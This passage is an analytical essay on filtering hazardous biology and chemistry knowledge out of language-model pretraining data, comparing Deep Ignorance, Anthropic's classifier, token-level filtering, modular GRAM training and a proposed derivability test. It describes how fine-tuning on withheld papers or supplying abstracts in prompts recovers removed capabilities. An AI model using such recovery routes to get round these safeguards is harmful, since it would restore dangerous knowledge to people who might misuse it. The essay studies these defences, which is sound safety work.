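These results support P2 for exact biological particulars, but only for models that predict without reasoning. ESM-2 produces its probabilities in one pass and can't write out intermediate steps, test a hypothesis or spend longer on a hard protein. The experiment therefore varied the size of R but gave the model almost no budget t. A reasoning model with the same sequences, a biology textbook and software for simulating proteins might recover more. It still seems unlikely to recover one family's history from general principles, for the same reasons that the genetic code is underivable. This experiment didn't test whether it could.

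The tasks also differ from what P4 is about. A model that predicts a natural viral protein badly lacks information about the protein that evolved, but it might still help someone find a different protein that does the same job. The mutation scores address this possibility only partly, since they concern small changes to known proteins.

In P3, removing under 1% of the sequences weakened the models on viruses but left average performance elsewhere almost unchanged. The loss affects people who study viruses for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers, because performance on viruses is what makes the models useful to them.

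The claim that the gap lasts holds only if the model isn't later trained on the removed data. Larger models and longer training on the permitted data did not close the gap, but further training on the removed data restored performance with little compute, and most of the relevant sequences are public. New measurements are a better candidate for control because a model can't reliably infer them and an outsider can't download them, although another laboratory could repeat them.

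## Specificity as the working rule in filters for text

Text rarely comes with labels like those that make protein sequences easy to sort, so a developer has to decide how to identify hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues note that several makers of leading models had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it or how well the filtering worked.

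The filters that researchers have described in detail select text by specificity, meaning how closely a text relates to a particular hazardous object, process or use. None of them checks whether a reader could derive what the text says.

### How Deep Ignorance selects documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around WMDP, the standard exam on proxy knowledge. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, written by specialists. Two collections of scientific papers accompany it: 24,453 papers on the exam's topics, including the ones behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter works as follows:

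1. **Collecting terms.** A large language model reads 15,231 of the papers on the exam's topics and lists scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text.
2. **Pruning the list.** The same model checks whether each term, taken alone, is relevant to biological risk. The researchers also drop a term unless papers on the exam's topics account for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. This leaves 6,178 terms.
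3. **Filtering.** Documents with at least two of the terms go to the classifier, which scores them in chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the program removes the whole document.

The 40% rule slightly resembles the "peculiarly responsible" test in export law, but it measures how distinctive a word is, not what the knowledge makes possible. A random sample of the terms includes many virus names, but also "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" (an enzyme that makes fireflies glow) and the brand name of a DNA extraction kit.

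Matching on terms alone caught 98% of the exam-related papers in a test set. Its precision was 58% when the other documents in the set came from WMDP's collections, and 44% when the set also included web pages that contained listed terms. The classifier is meant to reduce these false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a reminder to cover your cough "to prevent spreading pathogens", which contains a listed term but which the classifier lets through.

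The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents, roughly a third of them positive examples. Since nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, they used a language model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and magazine articles, so that the classifier would recognize the same material in other forms. They set the threshold for removal at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

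The study compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. In the main stage of training, it removed 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter does the same in that stage but uses the classifier in a shorter final stage that contains more scientific text. In the final stage, the weak filter removed 4.96% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.36%.

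Even with the classifier, the filter removed some unexpected documents, including an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think the filter's false-positive rate is probably high. They didn't measure it on the real training data, because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

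### What the filtered models could still do

The table shows the results for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A model that guessed at random would score 25% in every column.

| Filter | WMDP biology, choosing from four options | WMDP biology, without seeing the options | MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

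For the middle column, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. The model therefore could not compare the options, and the strong filter reduced performance to chance. When the models were shown the options together, the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance.

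One reason may be that people can often do well on multiple-choice exams without knowing the subject. On the full set of biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. The first column of the table leaves out these 405 questions.

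But a model that can answer without seeing the question may still have the knowledge. Suppose the options are that yeast makes dough rise by releasing carbon dioxide, by absorbing salt, by cooling the flour or by dissolving the crust. Anyone who has studied baking can choose the first without seeing the question. Something like this seems to have happened with WMDP, because the strong filter lowered the score on those 405 questions from 73% to 49%. If the model had guessed only from the length and style of the answers, removing biology papers should have made less difference.

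O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models' remaining success came from general test-taking habits. It could also have come from derivation, since a model that knows general biology can sometimes rule out an option that conflicts with it. WMDP doesn't sort its questions by whether the answer can be derived, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The drop to chance in the middle column fits P2, the premise that a capable reasoner can rederive principles but not particulars, but it is weak support. The models were small and had to answer without reasoning first, so both the reasoner R and the budget t were very limited. The exam also covers general ideas as well as particulars, so a low score doesn't show that the models lacked particulars.

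The gap held up fairly well under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on WMDP's collection of exam-related papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The models still fell short of the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. The protein models did recover after fine-tuning that took little compute, but those researchers used the same sequences they had withheld. In O'Brien's test, the attacker had about 24,000 papers, while the filter had removed tens of millions of documents. Part of the resistance may therefore come from how much the filter removed.

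Good attack data may also be hard to obtain. Making the WMDP exams and datasets cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting truly dangerous material would require more expertise. However, they point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands.

Supplying the missing text in the prompt was much easier than retraining. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of one paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers had asked for questions that an abstract would make trivial even for a non-expert, so the result shows that the models could still read biology but doesn't show that they could use it as a specialist would. A filter that removes particulars and keeps general knowledge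 leaves this reading ability intact.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous material, made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues tested a similar approach at Anthropic in August 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

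(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the margin when the models were given the answer options, and all of it when they weren't. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and models. Anthropic's unfiltered model had also learned so little of the material that the whole effect was less than three percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

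One of the scorers that Chen and colleagues tried makes the idea of resemblance explicit. They specialized a language model on hazardous text and compared its predictions with those of the original model. In simplified form, the score for a document d is

log p(d | specialized model) − log p(d | original model).

A high score means that exposure to hazardous text makes d look much more familiar. It doesn't show whether d contains anything a reader needs, or anything they couldn't work out.

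Chen and colleagues' final filter is a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. To test it, they had Anthropic's Claude answer WMDP questions, as examples of harmful documents, and ordinary chemistry and biology questions, as examples of harmless ones. The classifier got an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. But their most accurate classifier on these documents didn't improve the filter. They suggest this may be because Claude's answers to exam questions don't resemble the documents in a real training set.

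Both studies therefore used WMDP to build or choose the filter and also to measure its success. This is reasonable for testing whether a filter works on a chosen target, but it gives less information about dangerous knowledge that the exam doesn't cover, or about text that teaches the same facts in unfamiliar words.

### Filtering parts of documents

Rathi and Radford, who filtered single medical tokens and tried to preserve biology, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

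To label single tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable subject. They identified 600 features that responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second condition helps label words such as "insert" in "insert the catheter", which aren't medical on their own but are part of a medical phrase. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

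For the largest models, removing medical tokens hurt prediction of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 30. The models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects. Their answers to patients' questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

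When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing text more aggressively and training larger models, but this also hurt performance on the knowledge they wanted to keep.

A filter that works on tokens marks more precisely where medical text begins and ends, but it still selects by subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they trained the classifier to find text related to medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that improves medical ability. Some text may improve that ability without containing medical knowledge, and their filter would miss it.

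### Where specificity and derivability give different answers

The classifiers in all three studies respond to topic, vocabulary and resemblance to labelled examples. Whether a fact is derivable depends instead on what else the reader knows. The two criteria can conflict, but they often agree because specialist papers contain many measurements and other results that nobody could deduce.

Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about a bakery's loaf that stays fresh for 30 days. A baking textbook contains this exercise: the loaf has 400 grams of water in it, so how much heat does it take to warm that water from 20 to 95 °C? The worked solution is

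400 × 4.18 × 75 = 125,400 joules, or about 125 kilojoules.

The solution is only about the loaf, but anyone who has the question and the specific heat of water can reproduce it. The specific heat, 4.18 joules per gram per degree, is a measured value that appears in general handbooks and has thousands of uses. A reader couldn't work it out without relevant measurements or very good simulations. The table adds two documents on which the criteria agree.

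| Document | Specific to the loaf? | Derivable? | Filter by specificity | Filter by derivability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution about the loaf's water | Yes | Yes | Delete | Keep |
| Bakery's record of which preservative it chose | Yes | No | Delete | Delete |
| Handbook entry for the specific heat of water | No | No | Keep | Delete |
| Formula for the volume of a box | No | Yes | Keep | Keep |

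In both cases where the criteria disagree, filtering by specificity does less damage to ordinary science. Few people would miss the worked solution, while deleting the specific heat of water would affect every cook and engineer who used the model. But the specificity rule doesn't account for the fact that a model with the handbook can quickly redo the calculation, so deleting the solution achieves almost nothing.

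Specificity can also fail in the opposite direction. A general article on why bread goes stale might teach a model most of what it needs to design a similar loaf without mentioning the original. A narrow filter would miss the article, but one broad enough to catch it would also remove much of food chemistry.

### The dispute over narrow filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided that it wasn't the right fit. Removing only very specific information, such as material directly about the weapons, had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that more research might have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have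 greatly harmed legitimate science.

Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools returned, but this didn't give it enough assurance. The company preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, because it can update the classifiers when someone finds a way around them. Wei conceded that filtering might suit other risks, where the hazardous material has few legitimate uses.

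Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that such reports were useful but that the community needed more evidence. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple term list or several stages, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

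O'Brien pointed to his own results, in which WMDP scores fell to near chance without a notable drop in MMLU biology scores. But he agreed that precise cuts would probably be hard to make with simple filters.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "specific" covers filters of very different breadth. Wei's narrow filter removed material directly about weapons and had little effect. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a large effect, but it was broad by Wei's standard. It removed about 1,400 documents for every paper in the expert-labelled collection, including any page that used two terms such as "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase".

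O'Brien's team also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage, but left that model out of their comparison of filters. The model is public, so other researchers could test it.

The published tests are not well suited to measuring how much scientific knowledge a model loses when a broad filter is used. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college questions, but excluded its questions on virology and medical genetics because those overlapped too much with WMDP. This makes sense if the aim is to separate harmless knowledge from hazardous knowledge, but a working scientist would be most likely to notice a loss in the excluded subjects.

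Wei and O'Brien also had different standards of success. For O'Brien, an exam score near chance was a good result for a small model without tools. Wei wanted models that were "truly unhelpful" on the relevant topics, even when they could search for information. Their alternatives to filtering differed too. A company that runs its own model can screen conversations, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove such safeguards, so even imperfect filtering is more valuable for open models.

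Model size may explain some of the disagreement, but it isn't clear in which direction. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models also grew. Both results compare models of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be capable enough to be dangerous, because both have improved. None of these models was close to the size of a leading commercial one.

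It is unclear why Anthropic's narrow filter had so little effect. If the models had inferred the missing details from general science, more time to reason should have improved their answers. If they had learned the details from documents that the filter missed, supplying the surrounding text should have helped the models recall them, as in the storage tests on Wikipedia facts. If the tests mostly required general scientific skill, the deleted details may not have mattered much. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the deleted material was derivable. Wei published no figures that would help distinguish between the three.

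### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

To reduce the harm to science, O'Brien suggested that a developer could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy of it on the deleted material for registered specialists. With several hazardous subjects, though, this could require many copies. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one training run.

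GRAM adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. When a batch of training text belongs to one of those subjects, the training program applies the resulting changes to that subject's module. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, so a virologist could have access to virology but not to cybersecurity. Four modules allow 16 combinations.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a main test that used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized dangerous code. One GRAM model could match any of five models trained separately on differently filtered data. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the data, and resisted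 an attacker's fine-tuning about as well. The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic had not applied it to its commercial models.

A developer using GRAM still has to decide which text belongs in which module, and the experiments sorted it by subject. The method therefore doesn't provide a better criterion than specificity, but it makes mistakes less harmful. If a harmless virology paper ends up in the virology module, approved virologists can still benefit from it. This advantage disappears if the developer deletes the module before releasing an open model.

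Related methods try to reduce the dependence on accurate labels, or to avoid training from scratch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a model. Rathi and Radford explain the hope that, with this approach, a model might learn to sort unlabelled text correctly after seeing some labelled examples. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a model that is already trained and made of many specialized parts, called experts, and moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove. Some of that knowledge stays in the original experts, so the method ends with a light round of unlearning.

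The marker method in *Mark, Don't Erase* leaves the knowledge in the main model. Without the marker, the model scored about 18% on hazardous questions and kept 93% of its general score on MMLU. Guessing on a four-option exam would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model was declining to answer, not that it lacked the knowledge. Chen and colleagues had warned that users might be able to extract knowledge from models trained with markers, because the models still learn it.

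Removing a module doesn't stop a model from deriving what the module contained. In a forum discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, someone asks whether GRAM would still help once models can learn continually or learn the material from a long prompt. One reply is that it would, for two reasons. A company can monitor what its model reads and stop it before it gives dangerous instructions. Rebuilding the knowledge also takes more computing than already having it, since the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. Both reasons are sound for a model that a company runs itself. For an open model, only the second applies, and the extra computing needed will probably fall as models improve.

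## Turning derivability into a rule a filter could apply

The evidence so far counts against P5, the premise that a filter can tell principles from particulars in text. Grammar doesn't separate laws from accidental facts, and existing classifiers respond to topic instead. But a developer might be able to measure derivability, instead of judging it from the text alone, by training a model without the material and testing what it can work out.

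### A procedure and an invented example

The following procedure is a construction, not a description of an existing system. It turns the definition of derivability, with its reasoner R, starting knowledge y and budget t, into five steps:

1. Specialists write exam questions about a domain. Graders accept any answer that would work, so substitutes count.
2. The developer trains a reference model on everything except documents about the domain.
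3. The reference model tries each question with a fixed reasoning budget and no access to sources. The developer marks the questions it answers correctly as derivable.
4. The model tries each remaining question again with one document from the domain in its prompt. A document's score is the number of remaining questions that it enables the model to answer.
5. The developer deletes the highest-scoring documents and trains the real model on the rest.

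Suppose the domain is bread-making, with 100 questions and 1,000 documents. The numbers in this example are invented. The reference model uses reasoning to answer 60 questions, such as how much flour a baker needs for 30 loaves of a given size. After reading one document, it answers 25 more, such as which of five mills produces the flour that absorbs the most water. It never answers the other 15.

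| Document | Remaining questions it enables the model to answer |
|---|---|
| Flour mills' handbook | 12 |
| Bakery's process sheet | 9 |
| Report of a baking trial | 6 |
| Textbook chapter on how dough rises | 0 |

The textbook chapter answers 30 exam questions but scores zero, because the model could already work out all 30. The other 996 documents also score zero. The scores add up to 27, not 25, because two questions can be answered from either the handbook or the process sheet. The developer would delete the top three documents and keep the chapter, as the derivability proposal recommends.

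The closest published method to this procedure is a test of scientific discovery that Yang (2025) proposes in *Unlearning as Ablation* but has not carried out. A developer would make a model unlearn a result together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to the result. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms, and a proof checker would verify the answer.

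Yang's test relies on unlearning, which has worked badly, whereas a reference model never learns the material. The forget-closure also has no natural boundary. The axioms imply the theorem, so someone has to decide which steps towards it the model may keep, and that decision largely determines whether the model succeeds. But the reference model knows less than the released model will, because the released model also learns from the domain documents the developer keeps. The 60 questions are therefore probably an underestimate.

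### How existing methods score data

Researchers already use reference models to score training data, mostly to make training more efficient. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, give each example the score

(current model's loss) − (reference model's loss),

where loss is the penalty for a bad prediction and the reference model has trained on a separate sample of similar data. Training then uses the highest-scoring examples. With invented losses, three examples might compare as follows:

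| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Score | Their method | Filter that deletes whatever the reference model can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule the current model hasn't learned yet | 8 | 1 | 7 | Train on it | Keep |
| A rule it has already learned | 1 | 1 | 0 | Skip | Keep |
| A random batch number | 20 | 20 | 0 | Skip | Delete |

Both approaches leave out the batch number. On a million clothing images from the web, Mindermann and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps, so skipping unpredictable examples can evidently be harmless. But many of the unpredictable examples in that dataset had the wrong label. In a technical text, an unpredictable number may be a typo or a carefully measured constant, and the loss is high in both cases.

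Loss also measures how well a model predicts without reasoning, so the digits of pi would look underivable even though they can be computed. The procedure therefore uses an exam and a reasoning budget.

A derivability test also needs a reference model that has never seen the subject. *Rho-1* (2024) applies a similar subtraction to single tokens, but its reference model, according to *ssToken* (2025), was trained further on a high-quality dataset related to the task.

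Other methods could do step 4 with less compute. Trying 40 questions with each of 1,000 documents takes 40,000 attempts, and a real training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to score billions of documents by how much each contributes to performance on a benchmark, to train on the highest-scoring ones. A developer could use the 40 unanswered questions as the benchmark and delete the highest-scoring documents instead.

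The contribution can also be estimated from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. If a training step of size η on document D changes the parameters by −η∇L(D), the loss on question Q changes by about

−η ∇L(Q) · ∇L(D).

A large positive product of the two gradients therefore means the document helps with the question. *DAiSy* (2026) reviews several methods based on such products, including one that trains a smaller model to imitate the scores and refits it at intervals. The refitting is necessary because how useful a document is for training depends on what the model already knows, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. They also warn that a document's past contribution isn't evidence of its future value.

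So P5 is partly true. A developer could estimate derivability for a particular model, and might train a small classifier to predict those estimates. But the classifier's only input would be the text, so it would probably learn to rely on clues such as measured numbers and product names, and its scores would go out of date when the rest of the training data changed.

### Recall that looks like derivation

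If a few documents about the domain get into the reference model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it seems to derive. If this happened with 10 of the 60 questions, the developer would label all 60 as derivable and keep the documents that teach those 10 answers.

Keeping a subject out of training data completely is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text meant to date from 1913 or earlier. The model still had some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other serials that the library catalogue dated by the year the series began.

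Across the historical models the researchers tested, at most 0.9% of questions about events after the cutoff revealed any real knowledge. But the instruction-tuned versions of their own model showed such knowledge of only about a fifth of the events before the cutoff, which they were supposed to know, so a more capable model might have recalled more of the leaked material. Dates are also easier to filter by than subjects, since most books have a publication date.

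Mathematicians have had trouble telling recall from derivation even for problems they believed were open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to go through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they classified 13 as addressed, but only five of the solutions seemed new, and they found earlier solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that another Erdős problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro was credited with proving, turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

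One fix is to change the question so that the right answer changes. A model that has memorized how much flour 30 loaves need may give the same answer for 45, whereas a model that calculates will adjust the amount. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses such edits to look for memorized answers. Rewording the question without changing its meaning is a weaker test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes near-exact memorization from more flexible recall that survives rewording but still relies on learned associations between words.

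*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a statistical check for leaks. It adds further examples to the prompt, which usually makes a model more confident about data it hasn't seen and less confident about data it has memorized. The result is most useful for a whole set of questions, so it could alert a developer to leaks without showing which answers to distrust.

The best fix for this procedure is probably to add questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as the six-digit batch number on a particular sack of flour. If the model gets even one right, it was almost certainly trained on a document that should have been excluded.

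Guessing causes a similar error. If the 100 questions had four options each, and the model guessed whenever it couldn't derive the answer, a score of 60 would mean it had derived only about 47, since 47 + 53/4 ≈ 60. Asking for written answers avoids most of this problem.

### Labels that expire

A question that the reference model can't answer this year may be easy for next year's model. The developer would then have deleted documents that legitimate users wanted, without preventing anyone from getting the answer.

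Results on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open conjectures show how much the label depends on the model, the budget and luck. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the $300 limit, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but two of them in only one attempt out of three. It disproved another conjecture in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. With a $100 limit, only two of those six attempts would have succeeded.

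A developer should use the strongest reasoner available, allow it several attempts, and set a budget larger than a user is likely to spend. The label should include the model, budget and date, so that someone can repeat the test later.

The strongest available model has usually been trained on text about the domain already, so the developer would have to train a new one without that text. A small reference model was enough for Mindermann and colleagues, but here a small model would make too many facts look underivable. Training one as large as the final model would roughly double the compute needed for training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much compute as training the model did. Training reference models of several smaller sizes and extrapolating would take less compute, but the extrapolation could miss a sudden improvement in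 reasoning.

### Documents that work together

As with compilations in secrecy law, some of the 15 questions the model never answered might need two documents, such as one on how much water a flour absorbs and another on how much water a loaf loses in the oven. Both documents could score zero and so stay in the training data.

Testing every pair of documents isn't practical. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, so trying 15 questions on each pair would take about 7.5 million attempts. Some questions might also need three documents rather than two.

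The opposite problem is redundancy. In the example, the handbook has a score of 12, but deleting it alone removes the answers to only 10 questions because the process sheet still contains the answers to the other two. Mindermann and colleagues assume that each training example has little effect on the scores of the others. That assumption is reasonable for one small training step, but not for a filter that deletes thousands of related documents.

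The best fix is to test all the remaining documents together. After a first round of deletion, the developer trains a model on everything left and gives it the exam again. If it answers 70 questions, the remaining documents together provide 10 answers that the reference model couldn't derive. The developer can then look for the documents responsible and repeat the test. Each round requires more training, though a shorter run might give a useful estimate.

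### Harmless trivia and dangerous lists

Because derivability doesn't measure danger, most of what the procedure flagged in a whole training set would be harmless. Researchers have already built models that separate out similar facts, though not because the facts are dangerous. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that look up facts about particular entities in a database. During training, the developers exclude those facts from the loss, because such facts are easy to extract but hard to store in a model's parameters. A later version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), extends the method to spans of text that don't fit a fixed database format.

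The obvious fix is to test for hazard first, but the hazard test would then decide most of what gets filtered. It might be more useful to put hazardous particulars in a separate lookup database, which a company could make available to approved researchers and withhold from everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for filtered models that a company runs itself.

For a hazardous domain, the procedure's output would also be dangerous. It would be a ranked list of the documents that help most with questions people can't answer by reasoning, which is close to what someone planning harm would want. Even if every document on it were public, the list would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

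The developer could limit access to the list, delete the scores after filtering and publish only totals. Researchers already take milder precautions, such as requiring people to apply for access to the collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a filter works. A classifier trained on the scores would need protection too, because anyone who had it could run it on public papers and recover much of the list.

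### Three rules compared

The procedure implements one rule, which is to remove what is underivable. Existing text filters remove what is specific to a hazard. A third possibility is to remove whatever adds most to a harmful ability for each unit of useful science lost. One way to write its score is

h × d / u,

where h is the immediate drop in the harmful ability, d is the share of that drop likely to last, and u is the loss of useful ability.

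Suppose, as before, that the "hazard" is bread that stays fresh for 30 days. The numbers in the table are invented, and the third rule deletes anything that scores above 5.

| Item | h | d | u | h × d / u | Remove what is underivable | Remove what is specific | Remove the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution about heating the loaf's water | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | Keep | Delete | Keep |
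| Record of which preservative the bakery chose | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Batch number of the first loaf | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| Specific heat of water | 5 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.3 | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Obscure trial report on keeping cakes fresh | 12 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8 | Delete | Keep | Delete |
| Textbook chapter on why bread goes stale | 30 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.45 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

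The rules give the same result for the preservative record and the textbook chapter. The rule that removes underivable material does the most damage, as in the earlier comparison, because it deletes the specific heat of water. The rule that removes specific material fails to remove the cake report, which doesn't mention the loaf. The third rule looks best partly because the table supplies numbers that a real developer would have to measure.

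Derivability affects the third rule through d, which is why the worked solution gets a low value. But d also depends on whether a substitute would work, whether an attacker could retrain the model and whether users can look the fact up. The preservative record gets 0.8 instead of 1 because another preservative might do the same job. Developers have to estimate d separately, using derivability as a forecast, because they can't measure the harmful ability of every future model with every tool its users might have.

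Derivability matters mainly when two items are otherwise similar. If the worked solution had the same h and u as the preservative record, its score would be 20 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 2, and the developer would still keep it. The batch number can't be derived, but it scores zero because it contributes nothing to the hazard.

The published work closest to the third rule is Rathi and Radford's comparison of filters. They trained models with 521 million parameters after removing 3% to 50% of the tokens, and plotted the loss on medical text against the loss on biology text. For the same increase in loss on medical text, filtering tokens raised the loss on biology text less than filtering documents did. The comparison measures something like h and u, but only for a filter as a whole.

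Measuring h for a single document would be much harder, because one document among millions usually has too small an effect to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviors. A developer might therefore have to score groups of related documents, which would make both h and u larger and the choice of what to filter less precise.

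A developer also cannot assume that u is small on the grounds that filtering generally improves a training set. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, no existing quality filter is likely to do better than training on all of Common Crawl. This result concerns general performance, not safety, but it suggests that very large models can learn something even from text that developers usually discard. Deleting scientific papers may therefore harm a large model more than tests on small models indicate.

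The durability factor, d, may be easier to estimate than h or u, at least roughly. A developer could set d by how people obtained a fact, giving calculated results a low value and measurements and accidents of history a higher one. This would require no reference model, and the developer could use the full procedure only in the few cases where the value of d would change the decision.
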